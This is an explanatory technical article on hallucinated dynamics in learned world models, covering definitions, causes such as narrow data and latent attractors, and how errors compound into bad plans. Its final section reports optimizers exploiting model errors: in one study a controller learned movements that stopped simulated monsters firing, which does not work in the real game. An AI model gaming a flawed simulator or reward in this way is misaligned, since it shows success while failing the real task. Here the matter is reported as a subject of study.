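# Hallucinated dynamics in learned world models: causes, detection and remedies

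## What is a learned world model, and when does it hallucinate?

A learned world model is a neural network, or several in series, that predicts what will happen next in an environment, usually given an action. It has to learn the environment's rules from training recordings, because nobody programs them in. Robotics groups, game researchers and driverless-car companies use these models in place of the real environment, where trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

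A world model's predictions can look realistic but be wrong. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares predicted robot videos with real ones, gives a simple example. A robot reached for a piece of fruit, but the gripper closed without catching it and the fruit stayed put. Given the same first image and motor commands, a world model produced a convincing video of a successful grasp. Researchers call this kind of error a hallucination. The error can enter at more than one place, so it helps to know how the models work before defining the term precisely.

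### The parts

The dynamics of an environment are the probabilities p(z′ | z, a) of moving to each next state z′ from the current state z after action a. A world model approximates these dynamics from data.

A robot gets only camera images, which don't always show the whole state. A ball that has rolled behind a box, for example, is still part of the state. The model therefore keeps an internal state that it infers from the history of observations, as Reka's *WorldModelGym*, another benchmark, explains. The model's first component, the encoder, compresses each image into a latent, a much shorter numerical code. To study these failures, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained their own model in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. Their encoder turns a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, into a 64 by 64 grid of numbers between −1 and 1, about 37 times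 fewer.

The dynamics model then takes the latents so far and an action and outputs the next latent. In Hansen and Wang's design, as in many recent ones, it starts from random noise and removes the noise over a few steps (as few as four) to produce that latent. Different starting noise can produce a different latent, so the output is one sample from the model's distribution of possible futures, not an average over them.

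A decoder then turns the latent back into an image. The encoder and decoder make up the tokenizer, which engineers usually train first and then freeze while they train the dynamics model on its codes. Some planners work only on latents and need the decoder only when a person wants to see the images.

To predict further than one step, the model feeds its own output back in, which gives a rollout. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the one-step probabilities:

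p(z₁, …, z_H | z₀, a₀, …) = p(z₁ | z₀, a₀) × p(z₂ | z₁, a₁) × … × p(z_H | z_{H−1}, a_{H−1})

The model receives no real observations after the first step, so if z₁ is wrong, it computes z₂ from the wrong z₁, and so on. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole system as a conditional generator, which takes a first image and a list of actions and produces a video. The model is faithful to the extent that its videos preserve the consequences the actions would have had in the real environment.

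### What people use them for

One use is planning. The agent runs several candidate actions through the model, picks the one with the best predicted outcome, executes it, looks at what happened and starts again. This only works if the predictions depend on the actions. *V-JEPA 2*, a video model from Meta, passes a neat test of that. The researchers behind *V-JEPA 2* (2025) ran the same arm movement through the model twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. With the gripper closed, the predicted cup travelled with the arm. With it open, the cup stayed where it was. (Even the good rollout drifted a little: by the last frame the predicted cup sat slightly lower than the real one.)

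A second use is to train a policy, the rule or network that chooses actions, entirely on rollouts. This is called training in imagination. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, did it for the video game Minecraft with a system named Dreamer 4. They first trained the world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They then added outputs that predict actions and rewards, and finally improved the policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) on the model's own rollouts, without interacting with the game. In a thousand hour-long test episodes in the real game, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Finding a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it from recordings alone. Training in imagination is also attractive for physical robots, because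 a half-trained policy can break things in the real world.

World models are also used to test existing policies. 1X, a robot company, uses one to compare policies and to choose among saved versions of the same policy, and reports that the model's results correlate highly with real-world evaluations. But success rates can match even when the model is wrong about why a policy fails. For example, a robot might drop a cup in reality but never reach it in the model, and both count as failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) reports experiments on seven world models in which matching real outcomes did not ensure that a model reproduced the failures faithfully, even for the model that tracked success rates best.

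### From small simulators to general ones

*World Model for Robot Learning A Comprehensive Survey* traces early versions of the idea to the cognitive science of the 1960s, which proposed that mental simulation and planning rely on internal models, and to control theory soon after. In machine learning, Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term in 1990, with recurrent neural networks that predicted future observations and helped to train agents. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived it in 2018 with agents that learned to drive a virtual car and play video games inside simulations generated by a network.

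Those simulations each covered one small environment, whereas Dreamer 4 covers much of Minecraft and runs in real time on a single graphics processor. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as digging a pit or riding a boat, inside Dreamer 4, compared with 5 inside the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. Dreamer 4's memory reaches back 9.6 seconds.

Other systems have a broader scope. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, released in October 2026 as the successor to Genie 3, generates a world from a text description or an image, which the user can explore and change by typing. It supports about a minute of continuous interaction, and DeepMind lists possible drift in visual details and object permanence among its limitations. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) is a family of models with downloadable weights that handle language, images, video, audio and actions in one network. A Cosmos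 3 model can act as a simulator, by predicting the video that follows given actions, or as a policy, by outputting the actions itself.

### Two ways for a prediction to be impossible

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for detecting hallucinations, gives the most exact definition of them so far. Let R(z, a) be the set of states that could follow the present state z when the agent takes action a. A prediction is a hallucination if it falls outside R(z, a), meaning that it has negligible probability under the true dynamics. A state that could follow z only under a different action therefore also counts as a hallucination.

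This leaves two cases. In this example, an agent is in a maze corridor that runs left and right, with a wall above it, and its action is "move right".

- If the model predicts the agent on the far side of the wall, or a corridor from which the wall has vanished, the prediction lies outside R(z). No action leads there.
- If the model predicts the agent one cell to the left, the prediction lies inside R(z) but outside R(z, a). The agent could have got there, only not by moving right.

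The missed fruit belongs with the second case. The gripper might well have lifted it from a slightly different position, so the video breaks no laws of physics, and a viewer who didn't know the motor commands would see nothing wrong. Impossible states are easier to spot. *WorldPhy* (2026) analyses a robot clip in which an apple duplicates, with one copy in the bowl and another still in the robot's hand. In another clip, the gripper's tips close beside a cup, not around it, but the cup moves with them anyway. The assessments still mark both clips as fulfilling the instruction, which suggests that a check on task completion may be a poor test of physical accuracy.

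The sets grow with the number of steps in the rollout. Hafner and colleagues found that after a player had placed a few blocks, Oasis soon filled the scene with large structures that the player never built. Such structures are legitimate states of Minecraft that a player might produce with an hour of work, but not in a few seconds.

In a deterministic environment, R(z, a) contains a single state, so even a half-pixel error strictly falls outside it. In practice, someone has to choose a tolerance. The size of an error is also a poor guide to its seriousness, because two positions on either side of a thin wall may differ by a few pixels but lead to entirely different parts of the maze. Alrasheed and colleagues therefore define hallucination by reachability, regardless of the size of the error.

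### Three places where it can start

Reachable sets describe how a prediction relates to the environment but do not identify the faulty component. Hansen and Wang sort hallucinations by the stage of the model where they arise.

Perceptual hallucination starts in the tokenizer, before the model has predicted anything. When the tokenizer encodes a maze layout that was absent from training, the reconstruction may have the agent and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training set. The dynamics model may then predict correctly, but for the wrong maze. The reachable-set definition does not really capture this case, because it takes the encoded state z as given, and here z itself is wrong.

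Action-ignoring hallucination (their term is "action-marginalized") arises in the dynamics model. The predicted next latent hardly depends on the action, so the agent in the maze carries on down the corridor whichever way the user steers. Mathematically, the model has replaced p(z′ | z, a) with an average over the actions that people or policies usually took in that state:

p(z′ | z) = Σₐ p(a | z) p(z′ | z, a)

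A world model that ignores its actions is just a video generator that continues the scene in the usual way. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions within a batch, so that each example gets the actions from another. The model's predictions should then get much worse if it uses the actions, and stay about as accurate if it ignores them.

Hansen and Wang use the term "scene-diverging hallucination" for physically implausible events during rollouts, not for the small errors that accumulate in every long rollout. In the arcade game Pong, for instance, the ball teleports back into play after a player scores. They report that this type is most frequent in states that the training data cover poorly.

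The stages run in sequence, so an early error affects every later stage. If a video has an impossible ending, the cause may be the encoder, in which case training the dynamics model further would be wasted effort.

### Blur, chance and false sentences

A blurry prediction need not be a hallucination. If a grasp misses a piece of fruit, a blurred image of the fruit still on the table shows the correct outcome, while a sharp video of the fruit being lifted is a hallucination. Duan and colleagues therefore score the physical outcome separately from visual fidelity. Scoring the whole frame makes errors in the outcome even harder to detect, because most pixels belong to a background that never changes.

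In a random environment, one action can have several valid results, and R(z, a) contains all of them. If a model predicts that a die will land on two and the die lands on four, the model has not hallucinated, because two was also a valid result. We therefore cannot always tell from a single recording of what happened whether a prediction was a hallucination.

The definition also misses errors in probability. Suppose a grasp succeeds half the time, but the model shows it succeeding every time. Each rollout on its own is a possible future, so it passes the test, but someone using the model to evaluate a policy would greatly overestimate the policy's success rate. Detecting this error requires comparing many rollouts with many real trials.

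The term "hallucination" comes from research on language models, where it usually means factually incorrect text. In both kinds of model, the output is fluent but false. A world model's hallucination, however, is a wrong prediction of what follows from a particular state and action, so in principle one can check it by carrying out the action and observing the result. Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is more consequential in a world model because planners and policies use the rollouts directly, with no reader in between.

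### Coverage, shift and two kinds of uncertainty

Coverage is how well the training data represent the states and actions the model will have to make predictions about. The actions matter as much as the states. A dataset may contain ten thousand images of a junction in a maze and still cover it badly if the agent turned left every time.

An experiment by Hafner and colleagues separates the effect of seeing a region from the effect of seeing the actions taken there. Minecraft has an ordinary landscape, the Overworld, and two other regions, the Nether and the End, with different textures and blocks. A model trained only on Overworld video predicted poorly from starting images in the Nether. The researchers then trained a model on video from all three regions but supplied the player's actions only for the Overworld. On a scale where 0 is the pixel accuracy of a model trained without any actions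 and 100 is that of one trained with all of them, this model scored 76 in the other two regions. So the model could apply much of what it had learned about actions in the Overworld to the other regions, provided it had seen video of them. That is encouraging, although pixel accuracy over 16 predicted frames is a fairly lenient test of whether the model predicted the right events.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. It can come from a change in the scene, such as a new kitchen or a different robot, or from a change in who or what chooses the actions. Duan and colleagues include robot runs controlled by a policy instead of a human operator, which introduce hesitation, jitter and corrections.

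Shift and poor coverage often occur together, but either can occur alone. If a tenth of a large maze dataset comes from the east wing and the agent later works only there, the shift is large but the coverage may still be ample. Conversely, car crashes may be as rare in the recordings as they are on the road, in which case there is no shift, but the model has almost no examples to learn from.

Poor coverage leaves a model with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness in the environment, so no amount of data will remove it. For example, the maze could have a slippery tile on which the agent slides the wrong way with probability 0.1. After 10 recorded crossings, an estimate of that probability has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10), about 0.095, which is nearly as large as the probability itself.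 After 1,000 crossings, the standard error is under 0.01. The extra data has removed most of the epistemic uncertainty, but the outcome of the next crossing is still random, and a good model should keep predicting a slide with probability 0.1.

Epistemic uncertainty is hard to distinguish from randomness in the environment by looking only at a model's outputs. Hansen and Wang run the dynamics model several times on the same past and the same action, with different starting noise, and treat disagreement among the results as epistemic uncertainty. This is reasonable when the environment is close to deterministic, because the disagreement then has few other possible causes. It is less reliable in other environments, since even a perfect model of a coin toss would produce different results across runs. Disagreement can also be absent when the model lacks relevant data. A model trained almost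 wholly on successful grasps, for example, may show the fruit being lifted on every run.

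## Why does narrow data produce a plausible wrong future?

A model that predicts a successful grasp on every run may still fit its training data perfectly. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, the average difference between its predictions and the recorded outcomes. An action that nobody took adds nothing to this average, and a failure that happened only a few times adds very little. In such cases, the model's predictions depend on how it generalizes from the other examples, and it often predicts outcomes that are common in the data.

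### A perfect fit can ignore the action

Suppose a robot's operator always reaches for the fruit in the same way from a given starting position. The recordings then contain only one action for each starting position. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can ignore the action and still fit such data as well as any other model.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let z be the starting situation, a the action and y the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A model f(z, a) outputs a score, and a higher score means a higher predicted probability of success. Its average loss over n recordings is

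L(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(zᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty for a single prediction. Because the operator took only one action in each situation, the action is a function of the situation, aᵢ = π(zᵢ). Now take any model f, even one that is right about every possible action, and use it to build a second model that has no action input:

h(z) = f(z, π(z))

For every recording, h(zᵢ) = f(zᵢ, π(zᵢ)) = f(zᵢ, aᵢ). The two models make identical predictions on the data, so L(h) = L(f). They differ only when given a new action. If the gripper closes three centimetres to the left of the fruit, f can predict a miss, while h still predicts the usual success. More recordings of the same kind would not distinguish the models, because their losses are equal for any n.

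Xu and colleagues are careful about how far this goes. The result shows that a model may ignore the action, and a trained network may do better. Networks use the same weights in every situation, so what a model learns about moving left in one position can carry over to another. The Minecraft model that applied actions learned in the Overworld to two other regions is an example. Operators also vary their movements a little, which breaks the assumption of one action per situation. (Still, in the four released robot models that Xu and colleagues tested, predictions changed little when the action did.)

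Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, put a limit on how much a little variation can help. They compare a model's error when it knows the action with its error when it has to average its predictions over the actions that the policy might have taken. The difference is the model's gain from knowing the action:

gain = E[ D(p(·|z, a) ‖ p̂(·|z)) − D(p(·|z, a) ‖ p̂(·|z, a)) ]

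Here p is the true dynamics, p̂ is the model, E is an average over states and actions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. By the theorem, the gain is at most I(A; Z′ | Z), the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about the next state when the current state is already known.

The first term is the sum of the mutual information and the model's error about the average future. The second term subtracts the average of the model's errors about the separate actions, which is never smaller than the model's error about the average future. So the gain is at most the mutual information.

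With a single action per situation, the mutual information is zero, so knowing the action cannot improve the prediction. Skilled demonstrations come close to this, because a delicate task can leave an expert few ways to succeed. Bateman and colleagues write that a model trained on them can "rationally ignore" the action. But both sides of the theorem's inequality refer to the same distribution of states and actions, so the theorem limits what a model can learn from the recordings without proving that it will be wrong about other actions. Bateman and colleagues acknowledge that a model with suitable built-in assumptions could still extrapolate correctly.

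There is some evidence that trained models do take the shortcut. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others and measured how much the model's predicted representation changed. In all four simulated environments, the predictions changed less in regions where the goal had left the expert little choice, such as far from the block in a block-pushing task, where the expert usually heads straight for it. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because a small change can be correct, as when every push against a wall leads to the same place.

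Nam and colleagues also gave some models the true physical state, which rules out errors in vision, and tested them on new tasks that recombined familiar states and actions. Planning worked at least as well as before in tasks that only required moving through free space. In tasks that required contact, the prediction error often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000. A likely reason is that moving left has much the same effect anywhere in an empty room, so a model can reuse what it has learned, but the effect of a push depends on exactly where the gripper touches the object.

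### What 20 missed grasps are worth

Most datasets contain at least a few failures. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 grasps from similar starting positions and misses 20 of them, and suppose the action completely determines which ones it misses. The log loss for one grasp is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred, and its unit is the nat. A model that ignores the action can do no better than to predict a 98% chance of success every time. Its total loss is then

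980 × (−ln 0.98) + 20 × (−ln 0.02) = 19.8 + 78.2 = 98.0 nats

or 0.098 nats per grasp. A model that has learned exactly which actions miss has a loss of zero. Learning the effect of the action therefore reduces the average loss by at most 0.098 nats. (The reduction is smaller if the first image already contains clues about which grasps will miss.) If half the grasps fail, the same calculation gives ln 2, or 0.693 nats, about seven times as much. If none fail, it gives zero.

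The difference is even larger for squared error, which most video models use in some form. The table shows the most a model can reduce this error per grasp by learning the effect of the action, if it predicts success as a number between 0 and 1.

| Share of grasps that fail | Log loss (nats) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.098 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |

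The log-loss column is the mutual information from Bateman and colleagues' theorem, applied to a yes-or-no outcome. Xu and colleagues prove a related result for matched pairs, in which one action succeeds and another fails from the same situation. A model that ignores the action must give both actions the same score u, so its loss on the pair is ln(1 + e⁻ᵘ) + ln(1 + eᵘ). The minimum is 2 ln 2 at u = 0, which averages 0.693 nats per grasp. A model can get below this only by giving the two actions different scores.

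The average hides how much a single missed grasp affects training. Its loss is 3.9 nats, compared with 0.02 for a success, but misses are rare. If each training step uses 32 grasps picked at random, more than half the steps include no miss (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). Twenty examples may also be too few for the network to learn which part of a complicated movement caused the misses, so it may memorize them without learning a rule that applies to the next one.

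When the action-ignoring model is given the motor commands for a grasp that is certain to miss, 49 out of 50 of its videos will still show the fruit rising with the gripper, if it generates futures in the same proportions as its data. These videos are sharp and show something that does happen from that starting position, but not after those commands.

Differences in recording length can make the imbalance worse. Hansen and Wang trained on 260 episodes from each of 200 tasks, but an episode lasts 25 steps in some tabletop tasks and up to 1,000 in Atari games. When training picks frames at random, the longest games get 40 times as much weight as the shortest tabletop tasks. The 20 largest tasks supply 26% of the frames, while the 20 smallest, mostly short manipulation tasks, supply 0.7%.

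### The decisive contact fills few pixels

The grasp example treats success as a single quantity that the model predicts directly. A video model predicts whole images, and its loss is an average over every part of them. If the area where the gripper meets the fruit fills 1% of the image, the contact lasts for 5% of the clip, and 2% of clips show a miss, then missed contacts account for 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 100,000, of the terms in the average. The other terms cover successful grasps, the table, the wall and the robot's arm reaching for the fruit.

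*CAER* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a loss that gives more weight to regions affected by the action, shows how training can stall while predictions of contact are still poor. Each training step uses the gradient of the loss to find the small change in the model's weights that reduces the loss fastest. The gradient is the sum of one part from the contact region and another from the background. Training stalls when the two parts cancel, which can happen while each is still large. At that point, any small change that improved the predictions of contact would make those of the background worse by as much. The model can then produce a video that looks realistic on average but has the contact at the wrong moment or the object moving in the wrong direction.

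The latent state's limited capacity adds to the problem, because training for reconstruction uses much of it to represent the background. *TaskSense* (2026) argues that models trained to reconstruct whole images perform substantially worse when the objects relevant to the task are small or the scene is cluttered.

A model can achieve a lower pixel error by predicting a future in which almost nothing happens. *Frozen Flows Forget* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a latent model that predicts the frames between a starting image and a goal image in robot recordings. The original model never moved the object. The researchers retrained it in several ways and compared the results on five difficult demonstrations. The version with the lowest pixel error, 13.52, belonged to a group that scored between 19 and 31 on a measure of total motion. Versions in another group scored between 41 and 64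 for motion, but none had a pixel error below 13.68.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about the future. Many next frames are plausible, and a blurry, nearly static compromise between them has a low expected error. The experiment shows that choosing the model with the lowest pixel error can mean choosing one whose predictions omit the event of interest. It does not show that a model ignores actions, because their model receives a goal and no robot actions.

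### Why unfamiliar inputs give familiar outputs

A model can be wrong about failures because its loss puts almost no weight on them. This does not explain why the wrong prediction looks so normal, when one might expect a network to produce noise if its input is unlike anything in training.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested that expectation on eight datasets of images and text, with three different loss functions. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to drift towards a constant close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. The researchers traced this to the later layers of the networks, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals. The output then depended mostly on constants within the networks, which training had set close to that best guess. They also found exceptions,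 including adversarial inputs, which are altered deliberately to fool a network.

The best constant guess for a classifier with ten equally common classes has low confidence, at 10% per class, but for the 1,000 grasps it is a 98% chance of success. A model that falls back on its best constant guess would therefore predict success with high confidence for the grasps least like its training data. This extrapolates from Kang and colleagues, who studied classification and regression and did not test world models.

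Hansen and Wang found one hint that something similar happens in world models. They tested their model on ten tasks absent from its training, and shuffling the actions raised its error by only 12%, just above the threshold below which they count the actions as ignored. However, the tokenizer also failed on these tasks, so the dynamics model may not be the cause.

In the maze with the wrong walls, according to Hansen and Wang, the tokenizer mapped an unfamiliar scene onto the closest familiar one. Its reconstructions scored 38.3 decibels on a standard measure of accuracy for tasks in the training set, but only 17.3 for the ten unseen tasks, which corresponds to a squared error more than 100 times as large. Wan 2.1, a tokenizer trained on far more data, scored about 36.5 on both sets. This suggests that the cause was the narrow data rather than compression itself.

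Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, offer an explanation of why tokenizers behave like this. Take a latent z, decode it into an image and encode the image again. This round trip gives a new latent f(z). The map f is contractive if it always brings latents closer together:

distance(f(z₁), f(z₂)) ≤ C × distance(z₁, z₂), with C < 1

Repeating a contractive round trip makes every starting latent converge to the same fixed point, called an attractor. With C = 0.8, a latent that starts 10 units from the attractor is at most about 1.1 units away after ten trips. Real tokenizers are contractive only in parts of the latent space, so they can have many attractors, each attracting the latents near it.

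Several ordinary training choices make a network contractive near its training data. A small latent leaves no room for unusual details, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the output less sensitive to the input. Training on damaged images has a similar effect, because the network learns to give the same output for damaged and intact images. Hansen and Wang trained their tokenizer this way, having it fill in images with up to 90% of the patches removed. A network that is good at filling gaps with what is usually there may also replace unusual details that are present in the image.

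Fumero and colleagues prove that, if the round trip is contractive and the network fits its data well, each trip moves a latent toward regions where training latents are more common. They also trained 30 small networks on simple images such as handwritten digits and clothing. In the networks with the smallest latents, the attractors decoded into near copies of individual training images. These results concern still images, though, and most world models need no round trips during a rollout because they apply the dynamics model repeatedly. The results therefore don't show whether the dynamics model has attractors of its own.

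### Rollouts that return to familiar states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) looked for such attractors in the recurrent state space model, the dynamics model used in the first three versions of the Dreamer agent. The model combines a memory, updated at every step, with a random component that represents the different ways the next step could go. They trained it on images from four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, making a one-legged robot hop and making a two-legged robot run. For each task, they used five random seeds and trained for a million environment steps per seed. They did the same for a variant whose random component takes discrete values.

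They collected 50-step rollouts of every trained model from 1,000 starting states. In some rollouts, the model received the real image after each step and could correct its predictions. In others, it had only its own predictions, as it does when a policy trains in imagination. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of five extra networks to predict the next latent and measured how much their predictions differed.

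Berger and colleagues first compared a latent model's rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, which they identified by low and high disagreement. They also ran the analysis on a model that works directly with a low-dimensional physical state, such as the positions and speeds of a body's joints. From an unfamiliar start, the physical-state model became unstable. Its errors grew, its uncertainty was high, and the failure was obvious from its output. The latent model's rollout instead moved back towards the paths most common in its training data, whether or not a real body could have got there. The researchers call this attractor behaviour.

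Similar patterns appeared in all four tasks and in both versions of the model. However, the evidence is visual, consisting of plots that reduce the latent space to two dimensions, with a few example rollouts from the best training run for each task. The physical-state model appears in only one environment, a different simulated cheetah. The paper calls the attractor plots "observations rather than definitive findings".

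Their measurements of error are more solid. They trained an additional decoder to read the body's position from the latent, then compared it with the position in the real simulator after the same actions. For each training run and task, they used the 10 most familiar and the 10 least familiar starting states, with 10 rollouts from each. Every plotted average covers 500 rollouts. Without real images, the error grew over the 50 steps from both kinds of start. The uncertainty stayed low throughout when the start was familiar, but from unfamiliar states it began high and soon fell to the same low level while the error kept growing.

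When the model received real images after each step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, and those from unfamiliar states became more accurate as the rollout went on. The same decoder produced these predictions, so the decoder is probably not the main source of the error.

Part of the fall in uncertainty may come from how the researchers chose the unfamiliar states. They picked the ones with the highest disagreement, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The familiar states are better evidence because they started with the lowest disagreement. Chance alone should have pushed their uncertainty up, but it stayed low while the error grew.

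The attractor would explain why the ensemble fails to detect the problem. Suppose the simulated cheetah stumbles, and within a few steps the model predicts that it is running normally again. The five networks were trained on thousands of normal strides, so their predictions of what follows one agree. That agreement is justified for the state they receive, but the model made its mistake earlier, when it predicted the recovery from the stumble, and the networks' disagreement at later steps does not reflect that mistake.

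Berger and colleagues also checked the rewards, using all 1,000 starting states and five seeds, or 5,000 rollouts for each average. When the model had only its own predictions to work from, it systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. When it received real images, its reward predictions were accurate. They suggest that the familiar regions are those where the agent performs well. This is plausible because the agent collects its own training data as it learns, and once it is competent, it mostly records competent behaviour. Its data then resemble the 1,000 grasps with 20 misses, and a rollout that returns to familiar states will also have high predicted rewards.

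The cause of the attractor is still uncertain. Berger and colleagues suspect that it arises because these models learn their latents as variational autoencoders, whose training penalizes differences between the latent inferred from a real image and the one the model had predicted. If they are right, better uncertainty estimates would not be enough, and the latent dynamics themselves would have to change. They studied only recurrent models with small latents, and leave a formal account of the attractor and tests on other kinds of latent model to future work.

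## How does a wrong prediction become a wrong plan?

An overestimated reward, like those in Berger and colleagues' rollouts, does harm only when a planner or policy acts on it. The harm can be large even if each prediction was nearly right, because a plan depends on many predictions in a row and the planner chose the plan for its predicted reward.

### How a 1% error grows

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one. Now run the same policy in the model and in the real environment from the same start, and let d_t be the distance between the two distributions of states after t steps. Each step adds at most ε of new error, and the error already present cannot grow by passing through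 the same dynamics. So

d_t ≤ d_{t−1} + ε, and therefore d_t ≤ tε

A plan's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If each reward lies between 0 and R_max, the expected rewards at step t differ by at most tε R_max, and the returns by at most

Σₜ γᵗ tε R_max = ε R_max γ / (1 − γ)²

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh first proved in 2002. The largest possible return is R_max / (1 − γ), so the error is at most a fraction εγ / (1 − γ) of that. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 9% when γ = 0.9 and 99% when γ = 0.99. The bound rises because the planning horizon grows from about 10 steps to about 100, while the one-step error stays the same.

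The formula overstates the error for long plans because it counts some of the same probability more than once. If the model and the environment diverge with probability 1% per step, the formula allows their distributions to differ completely after 100 steps, but the probability that they have diverged by then is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected for this and found the exact worst-case error. When the model's rewards are right, this error is εγ / (1 − γ + εγ) as a share of the largest possible return.

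| Discount γ | Simple bound, ε = 0.01 | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 49.7% |
| 0.999 | 999% | 90.9% |

An ordinary mistake can produce the worst case. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step on which it holds a cup and has a 1% chance of dropping the cup at each step, but the model never predicts a drop. With γ = 0.99, the model predicts a return of 100, while the true expected return is about 50.

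When a planner compares plans, its choice can fall short of the best plan by twice the error in a single score, because the model may make the best plan look worse than it is and the chosen plan look better. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers a planner that compares rollouts of H steps and scores each between 0 and 1. Even if the scoring is perfect, each score can be off by up to min(1, Hε), where ε is the model's error per step, so the chosen plan can be worse than the best one by up to twice that. With a 1% error per step and 50-step plans, this bound covers the whole range of scores, so it guarantees nothing about the choice. With five-step plans, the planner is sure to choose the best plan if it leads the next best by more than 0.1.

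### The error has to be small where the plan goes

The derivation assumed an error of at most ε for every state and action. Training does not guarantee this, because it reduces the average error over the recordings. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the worst-case error is hard to limit or even measure.

The link between the two averages is the ratio of how often the plan visits a state and action to how often the data do:

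w(z, a) = d_plan(z, a) / d_data(z, a)

The average error along a plan equals the average of w times the error over the data, where w is how often a step occurs in the plan divided by how often it occurs in the data. Suppose the gripper closes beside the fruit in one recorded step out of 1,000, and the model is always wrong about those steps and right about all others. Its average error on the data is then 0.001. If a plan spends half its steps closing the gripper beside the fruit, w is 500 for those steps and the average error along the plan is 0.5. If the data contain no such steps, the denominator is zero, w has no upper limit, and a low test error on held-out recordings is no evidence that the model is right about those steps in the plan.

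Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use an exact identity for the gap between predicted and real return:

J_model − J_real = γ Σ d_plan(z, a) G(z, a)

Here d_plan counts the discounted visits the plan makes inside the model. G is the true value of the next states the model predicts minus the true value of the next states that really follow, where a state's value is the expected return from there on. An error therefore matters only if it changes the value. Predicting the wrong pattern on the tablecloth gives a G of zero, but predicting that a grasp succeeds when it really misses gives a large positive G, which raises the predicted return of every plan that includes that grasp.

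Training a model on more data from one policy can also make it more accurate for somewhat different policies. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained models on data from one policy and measured their error on increasingly different ones. The error grew as the policies diverged, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

### Optimizers find the errors in their favour

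So far the plan has been fixed in advance, but a planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted return, which selects for overestimates. Suppose every candidate plan has a true return of 0.5 and the model's estimates have independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 10 estimates will be about 0.65 on average. According to Reka, a sampling planner evaluates about 10,000 rollouts for each action, and the best of 10,000 estimates would be about 0.89. The larger search raises the predicted return without improving the plan. If the model also has a success bias, that adds to the overestimate.

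Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem in *World Models* (2018). In one of their games, based on the shooter Doom, monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. They trained a world model on 10,000 games played at random, then evolved a small controller entirely inside it. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that extinguished it. These movements don't have the same effect in the real game. The controller also received the model's internal state as input, which made the model's flaws easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

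Their remedy was to make the model's predictions more random, using a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so every policy looked excellent even without a search for flaws to exploit. Randomness helped with both problems, but only tests in the real game showed which temperature was best, and scores there varied widely (the standard deviation at a temperature of 1.15 was 556).

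An agent can also go wrong through its value function, a network that estimates the return from each state and saves the agent from simulating the whole future. A common training rule moves the value of an action towards

r + γ max Q(z′, a′)

where r is the reward, z′ is the next state and Q is the current estimate of an action's value. If the model invents z′, the target includes a value that no experience has ever corrected. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call these hallucinated values.

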